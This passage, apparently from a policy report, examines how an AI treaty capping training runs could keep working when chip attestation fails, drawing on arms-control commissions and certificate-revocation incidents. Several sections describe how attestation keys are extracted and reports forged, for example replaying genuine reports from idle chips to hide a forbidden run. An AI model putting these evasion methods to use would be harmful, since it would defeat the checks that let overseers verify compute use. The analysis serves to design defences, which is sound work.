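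The parties need to define the boundary between Grades 2 and 3, or they will argue about what counts as "too little support". They could ask whether the remaining checks would probably reveal a major violation before it was complete. In the running example, a forbidden run takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, while inspectors need more than eight weeks to visit every site once. Power meters cannot distinguish a forbidden job from a permitted one. By this test, the 80 sites without taps belong in Grade 3.

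The other 20 sites could stay in Grade 2 if their taps work independently of the chips. Each party would then have about 800,000 chips under the stricter rules and 200,000 under the lighter ones, and it could move its most urgent permitted work to the tapped sites. But if the taps sign their recordings with keys that the same attack can extract, the failure is Grade 4, and all 100 sites would have only meters and interviews as routine monitoring. The experts should first check whether the attack can extract those keys, because the answer could determine how much of each country's AI industry has to slow down.

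### Who or what triggers the special rules

A treaty could require both governments to agree that a layer has failed. This protects each from false alarms invented by the other, but it also gives each a veto. A state using the flaw to forge records would block the finding, so the rule is likely to leave the most dangerous failures unconfirmed. An honest state might also block the finding to avoid extra inspections.

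A panel of experts could decide by vote instead. The IAEA already uses outside experts in some vulnerability assessments, which are formal reviews of its equipment's security. These reviews are part of approving equipment for use, but the same skills would help in judging a reported flaw.

The voting rule largely determines which errors a panel makes. Suppose a panel has five members, each of whom judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others.

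| Votes needed to confirm a failure | Chance of missing a real flaw | Chance of confirming a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |
| One | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority does best if both errors are about equally harmful. Real panels would do worse, because government appointees may vote as their government wishes, and many AI chip experts work for the companies that make the chips. Members from third countries would help with the first problem but not much with the second. Experts may also wait too long for certainty. In 14 days, a party could complete a run at the ceiling with about 207,000 chips, a fifth of its fleet.

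An automatic technical test is faster and leaves less room for politics. A valid signature from a sealed, switched-off chip is a good trigger because it is practically impossible to produce by chance. Statistical tests are riskier. The IAEA usually sets the false-alarm rate of its material-accounting tests at a small value such as 1%. At 1%, a weekly test would have a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. START's rule for judging an object was much stricter. The object's neutron count had to exceed the background by more than four times the square root of the background, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 measurements. But even a well-calibrated test detects only the kind of failure its designers expected.

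These methods work better in combination. A successful forgery, or a vote by two panel members, could immediately trigger a provisional grade and measures that are easy to reverse. The parties would preserve their records, stop relying on new records from the affected chips, put inspectors on standby and hold off starting very large training runs. The panel would then have perhaps ten days to confirm or change the grade by majority, and the provisional measures would lapse if it did neither. A party that disputed the result could take it to the joint technical commission, but the confirmed measures would stay in force during the dispute so that a state couldn't delay inspections just by filing an objection.

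## Settling disputes about whether equipment has failed

Experts who examine the same chips can still disagree about the findings. In the running example, state A's laboratory might extract keys while state B's engineers insist that the method works only on chips with old firmware. Or both might agree that the flaw exists but disagree about whether a repair has fixed it. Under their nuclear arms treaties, Washington and Moscow send such disputes to joint technical commissions. These have settled many small problems and a few large ones, but they cannot decide anything that either government refuses to accept.

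### How the commissions work

The United States and the Soviet Union created their first commission, the Standing Consultative Commission, in December 1972 to handle questions about their early agreements on missiles and missile defences. Under its regulations, it had an American and a Soviet component, each led by a commissioner, and the two commissioners took turns presiding. Either could raise any matter within the commission's remit, bring experts and write to the other between sessions. The meetings were private, and the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

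Later treaties copied this pattern. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, had the Special Verification Commission. START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, had the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explains in *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) that the New START body had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, and that it could change technical details of verification but not the parties' substantive rights or obligations. Larger changes needed a treaty amendment, and therefore the consent of the US Senate.

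The members were government delegates, not independent experts. The White House's *Special Verification Commission* (1989), a classified directive, ordered the American delegation to the INF commission to carry out presidential instructions and put the Defense Department in charge of the working group on equipment. A commission could therefore reach a decision only when both governments wanted it. Podvig and Woolf (2019) point out in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that these treaties created no independent organisation to collect data, rule on disputes or enforce the rules. Each state judged for itself whether the other had complied.

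Much of the work was mundane. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) thanks Russia for responding to a complaint that some aircraft carrying American inspectors were not equipped for passengers. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012) set out how each side would demonstrate its equipment for playing back missile-test data. Privacy probably helps with such work, because an engineer can admit a fault without publicly embarrassing a government.

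### The CargoScan dispute

The most instructive dispute about equipment took place in March 1990 at Votkinsk, a missile factory in the Urals. The INF Treaty had banned the SS-20, a medium-range missile, but the factory could still build the SS-25, an intercontinental one. Both travelled in closed canisters. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the factory gate to check what came out, and the United States had built a large X-ray machine there, CargoScan, to see inside the canisters. Soviet officials had to approve the machine and its operating procedures before scanning could begin.

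In February the Americans declared CargoScan ready, and the Soviets disagreed. The official history by the On-Site Inspection Agency (1993), which carried out the American inspections, lists concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, the procedures for joint operation, and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about what the X-rays would do to the missile's solid fuel and which design details the images might reveal. The two sides disagreed about whether the machine was fit to start work, although nobody had found it broken.

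On 1 March a railcar came through the gate with a missile inside. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound while their governments talked. The inspectors watched it constantly there, alongside Soviet guards. Because of the delay, the factory owed its customer, the Defence Ministry, fines for late delivery. By Lifflander's account, Soviet managers put the bill at $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay it.

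On 9 March Soviet officials announced that the railcar would leave immediately and that others would follow without a scan. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He had the inspectors take photographs and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors could see three stages with flashlights, the number on an SS-25; the SS-20 has only two. The missile then left. Two more railcars with missiles followed later that day, after manual inspection but without X-ray images, and over American objections.

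Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The US Defense Secretary's representative to the Special Verification Commission led the American group, and an official from the Soviet defence industry led the Soviet group. In five days they agreed on changes to the machine that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what it could do under the treaty. The inspectors were scanning missiles by the end of the month. According to Lifflander, the United States classed the affair as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

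Joint custody helped because neither side could alter the missile while diplomats looked for a compromise. But it lasted only as long as the Soviets allowed, because the inspectors had a right to scan the missile but could not stop a train from taking it away.

The cruder check was probably more important. The treaty already let inspectors have a canister opened, so they could identify the first missile by eye when they could not use the X-ray. Without that right, Washington would have had to either accept an unidentified missile or accuse Moscow of a violation. Chips are harder to check this way, because an inspector who opens a server cannot see whether someone has copied a key. An AI agreement would need to name in advance fallback checks that use other evidence, such as power readings or a repeat of the declared work.

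The location of the talks also mattered. The commission normally met in Geneva, but the experts reached this settlement beside the machine, where they could deal with each objection in turn. In an AI dispute the equivalent would be the laboratory that holds the chips.

### Whether commissions need goodwill

Podvig and Woolf, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, conclude that the outcome of a dispute often depends more on politics than on technical facts. One of their three cases began in 1983, when the United States complained about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviets insisted for years that this one tracked objects in space. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, after American officials warned that the Senate might otherwise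 reject the START arms treaty.

The second dispute never became a formal complaint. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile essentially identical to an existing type except that it carried several warheads, which START would normally have forbidden. The United States decided not to object, and the commission found a way to count the missile as a new type. Russia would mark its launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container.

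The third dispute ended the INF Treaty in 2019. The United States told Russia in 2013 that it suspected a violation, and later identified the weapon as a cruise missile called the 9M729. The treaty's commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States never gave Russia the evidence that the missile had flown too far, and Russia denied the violation. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that the commission had not met since 2003. In Russia's view, this was because the United States did not want to discuss Russian complaints about American target missiles and armed drones.

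These cases are good evidence that a commission cannot save a treaty that one side no longer values. They are weaker evidence about equipment failures, because each concerned a weapon or a radar that one side had built on purpose. A flaw in shared chips damages both parties' evidence, and both can test for it. Podvig and Woolf also note that the two sides agreed on the facts about the Krasnoyarsk radar, even while they disagreed about whether it broke the treaty. They never agreed on the facts about the 9M729. Independent testing could at least establish facts that both sides accept.

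Deadlines like those in START could have forced an earlier meeting over the 9M729. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party with an urgent compliance concern could demand a special session. The other side had seven days to reply and could postpone the proposed date by up to ten days. The session could last no more than 30 days.

Even these deadlines are slow for AI. If A requests a session with a week's notice and B uses all the time available, the talks end on day 47. By then B could have completed a training run at the ceiling on about 62,000 chips, roughly 6% of its fleet. The protocol also had no rule for a session that ended in disagreement, and a government can stay away, as Russia later did from the New START commission. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens if the talks fail.

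### What earlier treaties did when nobody agreed

Some default rules already exist, and most of them favour the host. The INF commission wrote several into the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989. If the host objected to an instrument that inspectors had brought and they could not persuade it otherwise, they had to leave the instrument behind. Both team leaders recorded their views and sent both versions to their authorities.

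CargoScan also had a default rule for breakdowns. If the inspectors could not repair the scanner within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. But if the host or events outside anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to stay until the scanner worked. The host therefore gained nothing by sabotaging it.

The memorandum was less favorable to inspectors at other sites. If their measuring or weighing equipment failed through no fault of the host, the host did not have to prove in another way that a large container held no banned missile. This was tolerable because one missed container mattered little among hundreds of inspections. The same rule would be intolerable in an AI agreement, because a systemic flaw would deprive the verifier of its main evidence and leave it no right to a substitute. An AI agreement should instead entitle both sides to other checks when equipment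 fails through neither side's fault.

START's protocol offers a useful idea for technical decisions. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty had five parties. Once the United States and at least one other party had signed an agreement in the commission, the rest had 30 days to object, and silence normally counted as consent. A government could still block a decision, but it had to say so and give its reasons.

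### Who holds and tests the suspect chips

Neither party should hold the suspect chips alone. Their owner could swap them or change their firmware, and the other side could study their design or keep copies of their keys. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with a similar problem in 2017. Its seventh agreement allowed each side to put its own seals on the cases that held the inspectors' radiation detectors while the detectors were in the host country. The parties opened the cases only when both were present. If a seal broke on the way to a site, the two team leaders decided whether to use the detector, and either side could ask for another test.

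Chips could travel under the same double seals. For each type, the parties could draw 120 chips at random from each fleet. From each 120, A's laboratory, B's laboratory and a neutral one would receive 30 each, and the last 30 would be spares, because some tests destroy the chip. The sample would be 240 chips out of two million, so they could stay in custody for months at little cost, unlike the missile at Votkinsk. None should return to service, because a laboratory might have kept a key.

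A successful signature in the sealed-chip test is conclusive even if the laboratory is not neutral. To judge how much a failure to produce one means, the commission could measure each laboratory's skill beforehand by giving it chips with planted flaws. If three laboratories each find 80% of these flaws, the chance that all three miss a real flaw is 0.8%, provided that their misses are independent. Laboratories that use the same technique would tend to miss the same flaws, so the parties should choose laboratories with different methods.

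Other questions require judgement, such as whether an untested attack is feasible, whether a repair is adequate, or whether somebody tampered with a device. Neutrality matters much more for these questions. In the previous section's example, a majority of five members who were each right 80% of the time erred in 6% of cases. If one member always votes for A's position and another for B's, their votes cancel whenever the two states disagree, and the remaining three err about 10% of the time. If each state controls two members, the fifth decides alone and errs 20% of the time. A panel with a neutral majority can therefore tolerate a few members loyal to either state, but a panel of four national experts and a chairman is not independent.

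Neutral laboratories may be hard to find, since few organisations outside chipmakers and intelligence agencies can probe advanced chips. Universities and testing firms in countries that use the chips but belong to neither side would be the obvious candidates. The parties should approve and pay several of them in advance, because during a crisis each government would have a reason to reject any laboratory the other proposed.

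### Protecting secrets during the tests

Three parties have secrets to protect. The chipmaker has its design, the chip's owner has its software and models, and the laboratory that found the flaw has its method of attack.

The Soviets had the same worry about their missile, so the INF memorandum let CargoScan image only one section of the SS-25, the 307-centimetre cylinder of its second stage with short margins at each end. The Soviets could shield the rest, and they could check the limit with their own instruments instead of trusting an American promise. Before each scan they placed radiation detectors on the outside of the railcar, and both sides read them afterwards. If the X-rays had strayed outside the agreed zone, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and start again.

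A chip laboratory could work on the same principle. The experts would record which firmware the chips ran, and the owner would then clear its own software from them before they were sealed. The laboratory would report an agreed list of facts, such as the chip type, the firmware version, whether extraction succeeded, how long it took and what equipment it required. Engineers from the chipmaker could watch, and the raw measurements would stay in the laboratory under both parties' seals. The signing test also keeps the method of attack secret, because the laboratory that found the flaw can work in a closed room while the experts outside need to see only the message and the signature.

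Someone will eventually allege that a design has leaked. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) concerns a standing commission that settles confidentiality disputes under the chemical weapons ban. An AI agreement could set up a similar commission so that the tests can continue during such a dispute.

In an AI agreement, a party that blames the other for a failure should have to show its measurements to the panel and to the accused, even if other information stays secret. Under New START's fourth agreement, inspectors who found that somebody had tampered with a sealed container had to give the host the supporting data before they left the country. That rule would have helped in the 9M729 dispute.

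### If the experts split

The commission will probably work by consensus, because neither government would let the other outvote it. The parties can still decide what happens when they don't reach consensus. In the older commissions, nothing happened. In an AI agreement, the panel's finding, which already stays in force during a dispute, could become final unless both governments agreed to set it aside.

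Different disputes call for different defaults.

| Disputed question | Rule if the commission cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker extract the keys? | One successful demonstration settles it; without one, the panel's majority stands |
| Does a repair or replacement work? | The new device may run, but its records do not count until a majority of the neutral laboratories accepts it |
| Did a party cause the failure? | The parties treat it as a no-fault failure and keep the chips and data in case new evidence appears |
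| May inspectors use a disputed instrument? | It stays under joint seal at the site while they use an agreed simpler check; after 14 days the panel decides |

The second rule needs a deadline for the laboratories, perhaps 30 days, or a party that benefits from the extra inspections could prolong them by raising one doubt after another. The third rule will let some saboteurs go unpunished for a time, but punishing a state on evidence that has failed to convince a neutral panel would do more damage to an agreement that depends on states reporting their own flaws. The fourth rule would have suited CargoScan, where the Soviet objections were specific enough for experts to resolve in five days once they met.

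A determined government can ignore any of these rulings. The defaults should therefore be steps the other side can take alone wherever possible. For example, B can stop counting A's records as evidence on its own, but it needs A's cooperation to send inspectors into A's data centres.

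## Revoking keys and replacing devices across a whole fleet

Once a demonstration has confirmed that attackers can extract the attestation keys, the parties have to stop trusting the keys in two million chips, then find a way to trust those chips, or new ones, again. *Revocation* means formally withdrawing trust from a key or certificate, so that its signatures no longer count. Browser makers, chipmakers and the Estonian government have all had to do this at short notice. Publishing a revocation is quick, but replacing the keys has taken between five days and several months, and some flaws will last as long as the hardware.

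### How revocation works

A verifier trusts a chip's signature because a chain of certificates links it to a root key, which the manufacturer guards closely. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, and those sign a certificate for the key inside each device. The device often signs its reports with another, temporary key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an Nvidia Hopper GPU creates an attestation key when it boots and signs it with its built-in identity key. The verifier checks each signature in turn until it reaches a root it already trusts.

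Anyone who steals a key can forge everything below it in the key hierarchy. A thief with a device key can impersonate only that chip, but the root key makes it possible to forge identities for chips that never existed.

To revoke a certificate, the issuer adds it to a signed list, and verifiers reject any signature that depends on it. One entry for an intermediate certificate invalidates the signatures of every device below it. The list protects only the verifiers that fetch the latest copy. No higher key certifies the root certificate, so verifiers have to delete it from their own software.

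Chipmakers can also address flaws that affect a whole fleet with the *security version number*, a counter that goes up when a firmware update fixes a security flaw. In many designs, the chip calculates its signing key from a permanent secret and the version number, so the update also gives it a new key. Intel explains that in one of its firmware systems, a higher number puts the device in a new key group, and the device must obtain new keys before anyone trusts it again. Verifiers can then refuse the old keys.

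A patch alone does not help if an attacker has already copied a key, because the attacker can keep producing valid signatures until verifiers reject that key. New keys do not help either if they are derived from a permanent secret the attacker has, because the attacker can calculate them too.

| What the attacker can get | What cures it |
|---|---|
| No keys, only a way to disrupt the software | A software update |
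| Signing keys, but not the permanent secret, and an update can close the hole | The update, then new keys and revocation of the old ones |
| The permanent secret, or each new key as the chip makes it | New hardware, or physical protection around the old hardware |

The parties will rarely be able to show that nobody copied a key before the update. They should therefore replace the keys after any flaw that could have exposed them.

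### DigiNotar and Estonia's identity cards

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July, revoked the ones it found and did not tell the public. Somebody used one it had missed, a false certificate for Google, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. An Iranian user exposed the attack in late August.

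DigiNotar could not produce a complete list of the false certificates, so the browser makers stopped trusting all of its certificates within days, which also cut off honest customers. Microsoft held back its update in the Netherlands for about a week to give the Dutch government time to replace its certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

The Estonian case of 2017 was closer to a no-fault failure. Researchers found that a software library on Infineon's security chips generated weak keys, so that anyone with enough computing power could work out a private key from its public one. The ROCA flaw affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and vote online. The authorities learned of it at the end of August and announced it on 5 September. They did not suspend the certificates until the night of 3 November, and nobody had found a misused card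 by then.

Engineers used those two months to prepare an update that moved the cards to a different signature method, which the chips already supported. Most holders could then renew their certificates online and keep their cards. Estonia accepted two months in which forgery was possible because suspending the cards immediately would have left people with no replacement. Designers of treaty hardware could deliberately include a second signature method to allow the same kind of update.

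### Intel's recovery procedure

In August 2018 *Foreshadow* described a software-only attack on Intel processors. The researchers extracted Intel's attestation keys, forged attestation responses, and reported that the extracted keys affected millions of devices. Intel's scheme at the time put many chips in one group and hid which of them had signed a report, so an attacker with one key could impersonate any member of the group. Intel changed how the processors clear their memory and raised the security version number. According to the security company Anjuna, Intel's attestation service also stopped accepting the old group of keys. Intel had to revoke keys again in 2020 after a related attack called SGAxe. The Hacker News (2020) reported that Intel would invalidate all previously signed attestation keys.

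Intel calls this procedure TCB Recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. The main difficulty is timing. Intel explains that if every machine without the update immediately became "out of date", a service might have to turn away a large share of its users. Intel therefore gave these machines a grace period. At first, every verifier had to use Intel's own service, so the same policy applied to all of them, however cautious they were.

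Verifiers can now choose when to start applying a new standard. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for the recovery that began in February 2026. A verifier could apply the new standard from 10 February 2026, but one that keeps the default settings will not apply it until 10 February 2027. Two verifiers can therefore check the same machine on the same day and reach opposite conclusions. Engineers can install some of the fixes while a machine is running, but others need new start-up firmware and a full restart.

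A year is far too long for an AI agreement, because in that time a party with a million chips could complete about 126 training runs at the ceiling.

### DigiCert's five days

DigiCert, a large American certificate issuer, had to revoke 83,267 website certificates in July 2024 because of a mistake in how it checked that customers controlled their websites' addresses. One way DigiCert checks this before issuing a certificate is to ask the customer to add a random value to the address records, and it had sometimes left out an underscore that the rules require (DigiCert, 2024). Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke every affected certificate.

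The revocation took five days. According to Rowley (2024) in *DigiCert*, an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, many customers did not see the warning in time, and some took it for a phishing email. Most had no automatic way to replace a certificate. Some ran critical infrastructure and could not finish in time without interrupting it. DigiCert tried to identify which customers had exceptional reasons for delay, but the review overwhelmed its staff, so the company gave up and extended the deadline for nearly everyone.

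One customer, the health-payments company Alegeus, went to court, and about three and a half hours before the 24-hour deadline a judge barred DigiCert from revoking the company's certificates. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry's rule-making body, the CA/B Forum, summarises the arguments. Alegeus said that millions of people would lose access to their health accounts, that the mistake was DigiCert's, and that a seven-day delay would do little harm. The industry's rules oblige customers to accept immediate revocation, but the court had not received all of the contract documents. The presentation proposed requiring issuers to contest such orders.

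In the bug-tracker discussion, Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team suggested that issuers could avoid some mass revocations by checking control of an address by several methods from the start. If one method later proved faulty, the certificates could stay valid because the other checks had also succeeded. Chips could have a similar safeguard if a separate module on each server, with a design not copied from the AI chip, signed the same records with its own key. If the chip proved flawed, every record would still have one good signature.

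### TEE.fail

Updates and new keys dealt with Foreshadow and ROCA, but they cannot fix TEE.fail, a physical attack on the protected areas that server processors set aside for sensitive work. Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue published the attack in October 2025. *TEE.fail* reports that hobbyists could carry it out with less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software running inside the protected area.

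Once the team could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They could then run AI work with no protection and still pass Nvidia's check. A state could use the same trick to hide a forbidden training run by submitting real reports from idle chips elsewhere.

Neither AMD nor Intel promised a repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how current processors encrypt memory. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a hardware fix was not realistic that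 year. AMD has been more flexible about flaws that firmware can fix. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

When the attack became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it. The companies and networks that rely on these processors responded mainly by checking who has the machine. Intel now supports "ownership endorsements", in which an operator signs a statement that it owns a particular machine. Sakurai proposes a version that works across several makers' processors and lets the owner revoke a machine without waiting for the manufacturer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, found that every network that published a response either already limited entry to approved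 operators or does so now.

This approach suits a customer who trusts a cloud company's physical security more than a stranger's. It does little for a treaty, where the operator is the suspect. Sakurai's design also explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines.

The attack is also quick, taking about 15 minutes according to the Ritual developer. At that pace, 20 technicians working eight hours a day could extract keys from the servers behind 100,000 AI chips in about 20 days, assuming eight chips per server. Ansari's view that a state could not plausibly probe thousands of chips one by one looks too optimistic for an attack this quick.

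### Why a treaty party cannot act like a browser maker

A browser maker can decide alone to stop trusting a certificate issuer and send the change to its users. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting the issuer Entrust, and many of the failures behind that decision were slow revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). A website that loses its certificate can buy another from a different issuer, and its owner wants the replacement to work.

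State B can easily reject State A's records, but it has no other source for them, and it cannot install new keys in A's data centres or choose A's chips. A cheating state would have a reason to let the repair take years.

The chipmaker is a further problem because it holds the root key and is subject to one country's laws. If that country is A, A could press the company to revoke the certificates of B's chips during a political dispute, or to delay revoking those of its own chips. A court could do the same by accident, as the Alegeus case suggests.

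The treaty should therefore have its own certificates. When registering a chip, the parties would sign a certificate for its identity number, much as an owner does in Sakurai's design, and a record would count only if both this certificate and the manufacturer's were valid. The treaty certificate could not make up for a leaked key, but the parties could revoke it without asking the chipmaker or interrupting service for banks or hospitals that use the manufacturer's certificates for their own security.

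Separate certificates also make it easier to choose between revoking too early and too late. Immediate revocation stops honest users only if their chips or software refuse to work without a valid certificate. An AI agreement can stop accepting a chip's records as evidence and still let the chip run permitted work. The chip should keep sending records, since a forger would have to keep false records consistent with the power meter readings and might make a mistake.

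### A revocation clause

The clause should make it easy to stop trusting a device and harder to trust it again. Readmitting a device by mistake gives a cheating party a trusted source of false records, which is worse than the inspections and downtime caused by a mistaken revocation.

| Step | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stop counting new records from the affected type, on both sides | Automatic after a successful forgery, or two members of the expert panel | The same day |
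| Revoke the treaty certificates | A majority of the panel | Within ten days |
| Approve a repair or a new device | A majority of the neutral laboratories | Within 30 days of receiving samples |
| Issue new certificates | The panel's custodian and one government, after inspectors have watched the new keys being made | Site by site |
| Count the new records | Automatic, unless the panel finds a fault | After a 30-day trial |

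The treaty's signing key could enforce these votes. The parties would split it into three shares, one each for A, B and a neutral custodian who follows the panel's majority, so any two shares can produce a signature. Neither government alone could then revoke the other's certificates or block a revocation the panel had approved. The custodian would be an obvious target for bribery and hacking. Both governments should receive a copy of every signature at once, so that neither can use the key in secret.

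There should be no grace period for evidence, because even a five-day delay like DigiCert's would be risky: a million chips could complete a run at the ceiling in less time. The grace period should apply only to restarting machines and installing new keys. The parties should also agree in advance which critical services go last, since DigiCert could not sort out the exceptions during the emergency. If each party exempted 20,000 chips in this way, those chips would need about 145 days to complete a forbidden run.

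Certificates should also expire automatically. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), Intel's draft format for ownership endorsements, has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement and recommends short lifetimes instead, though Intel's own tool defaults to five years. A treaty certificate might last 90 days, which would limit the harm if a verifier missed a revocation notice and still leave time to settle a dispute about renewal.

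Each party would have to change its own law so that a court cannot suspend a key revocation made under the treaty. A company that suffers a loss as a result could claim compensation from its government afterwards.

### What a repaired device has to pass

Engineers have to fix the vulnerability before the chips make new keys, or an attacker can steal those too. Each chip must then prove its identity without the old key. Otherwise, somebody with a copy of that key could request a new certificate for a fake chip, which would keep passing as genuine after the old key was revoked. Inspectors should therefore check the serial numbers of each server and its chips against the register, and watch as the chips make their new keys.

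A repair would have to pass two sets of tests. To test the design, the laboratories would repeat the original attack, and any variants they can think of, on repaired samples. They would also confirm that the verifiers' software rejects records signed with an old key, a check that is easy to overlook, as Intel's default settings show.

At each site, inspectors would then pick 300 chips at random, check their serial numbers again and have each chip sign a fresh message. If 1% of the site's chips had false certificates, this check would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. During the 30-day trial, the verifier would compare the new records with power readings and re-run samples of the declared work. Records would count only from the date of the new key, which leaves open what the old signatures still prove.

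### Two repairs for a million chips

The timetable in the running example depends on whether the flaw is in the firmware or the silicon. Suppose first that it is in the firmware and the permanent secrets are safe. Engineers take 30 days to write an update, and the laboratories use their full 30 days to test it. Each party's 12 inspection teams then visit the other's sites.

A team would have one week at each site to watch 10,000 chips make new keys. With eight chips to a server, each of its five inspectors would have to handle 50 servers a day, or one about every ten minutes, leaving little time for anything else. The teams should start with the 80 sites without network taps, since the verifier knows least about those. They could finish these in just under seven weeks and the other 20 by the middle of the ninth week. With the 30-day trial, the last site's records would count again after about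 five months. Even a quick repair would therefore leave a dangerous gap, because a party's whole fleet could do about 50 forbidden runs' worth of computing in that time.

If the flaw is in the silicon, the repair takes years. Ansari's lower estimate for developing new on-chip mechanisms is 18 months. If the factories then delivered 50,000 chips a month to each party, replacing the fleet would take another 20 months, bringing the total to a little over three years.

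Physical protection could cover part of that gap if the attack requires opening the server, as TEE.fail does. Inspectors would lock the servers in cases with both parties' seals, and the chips would then make new keys. This order matters because someone could have stolen the old keys long before. Elod raised this worry about second-hand processors in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's forum. Treaty chips would also need an equivalent of the factory reset on Intel's processors, which creates a new identity. Bronk and colleagues note that after such a reset, old endorsements no longer match the machine.

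A technician cannot repair a broken server without breaking its seal. If 5% of servers needed opening each year and the broken ones waited for the next routine visit, about ten of a site's 1,250 servers would be idle when the inspectors arrived. Losing less than 1% of capacity is a small loss compared with replacing every chip. But seals do not stop software attacks. Tom's Hardware reported that a flaw called Fabricked let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access.

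Replacement also creates a new way to cheat. The old chips have a faulty key but compute as well as ever, and each party would have a million of them to dispose of. If one in ten disappeared, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a forbidden run at a site unknown to inspectors. The parties should replace chips one for one, and certify a new chip only after inspectors have watched an old one being destroyed.

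## Restraining activity while checking is impaired

Repairing the attestation layer could take from five months to more than three years. Throughout the repair, each party would have a million working chips, and the other party could not tell what most of them were doing. A *standstill*, a temporary duty not to begin or expand specified activities while checking is impaired, reduces what a party could gain by cheating during that time. But someone must also check compliance with the standstill, and because one of the layers for doing this is missing, terms that look strict may restrain very little.

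### What to stop and what to leave alone

The standstill should mainly stop large training runs. It would bar new runs above a temporary ceiling, set lower than the usual one. A run already under way could be paused without losing its progress, because engineers routinely save a model's state and resume from it after a hardware fault. The operator could save the run, deposit a hash of the saved file, and wait for the standstill to end.

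Chips should stay where they are, since nobody can meter them in transit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moved AI chips, even in normal times. The treaty would also count broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. Operators should not connect separate clusters either, because linked sites could finish a forbidden run much sooner than any one of them alone.

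Logs need protection from the first hour. Many data centres delete old logs automatically, and operators would have to switch this off. The repair may be a firmware update, which can also erase traces of forgery, so the operator should store a copy of the old firmware and logs under both parties' seals before installing the update.

A standstill should leave alone whatever the agreement never restricted. In the running example, the agreement caps training and lets each party run finished models as it likes, so hospitals, banks and software companies could keep using them. In the first few days, each party could deposit a hash of every model in service, and it would have to explain any new model that appeared later. This would not expose a model that a government used only in secret.

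Existing models can also help to develop new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models could not yet do this well enough to matter much, but models do far more research now. An agreement that limits AI research would have to extend its standstill to some uses of existing models, but one that caps only training should not add that restriction when a chip turns out to be faulty.

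### A shutdown, a lower ceiling or a freeze

| Measure | Cost | Checking without attestation | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Very high | Easy, with power meters | Stops nearly all of it on declared chips |
| Lower training ceiling | Moderate | Hard, except at sites with network taps | Small on its own |
| Freeze on changes | Low | Fairly easy, with seals and site visits | Protects evidence and keeps chips in place, but existing clusters can still train |

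A full shutdown is the extreme form of the precautionary pauses that Baker and colleagues list. An average site in the running example draws about 10 megawatts when busy and almost nothing when switched off. Even if the meters missed anything below 2% of normal power, a cheater could operate only 200 chips there, which would take about 40 years to complete a run at the ceiling.

The problem with switching off chips is the cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a million chips would cost about $31 billion. If chips last four years, a party that switched off a million of them would waste about $650 million of hardware a month, and the lost services would probably be worth more.

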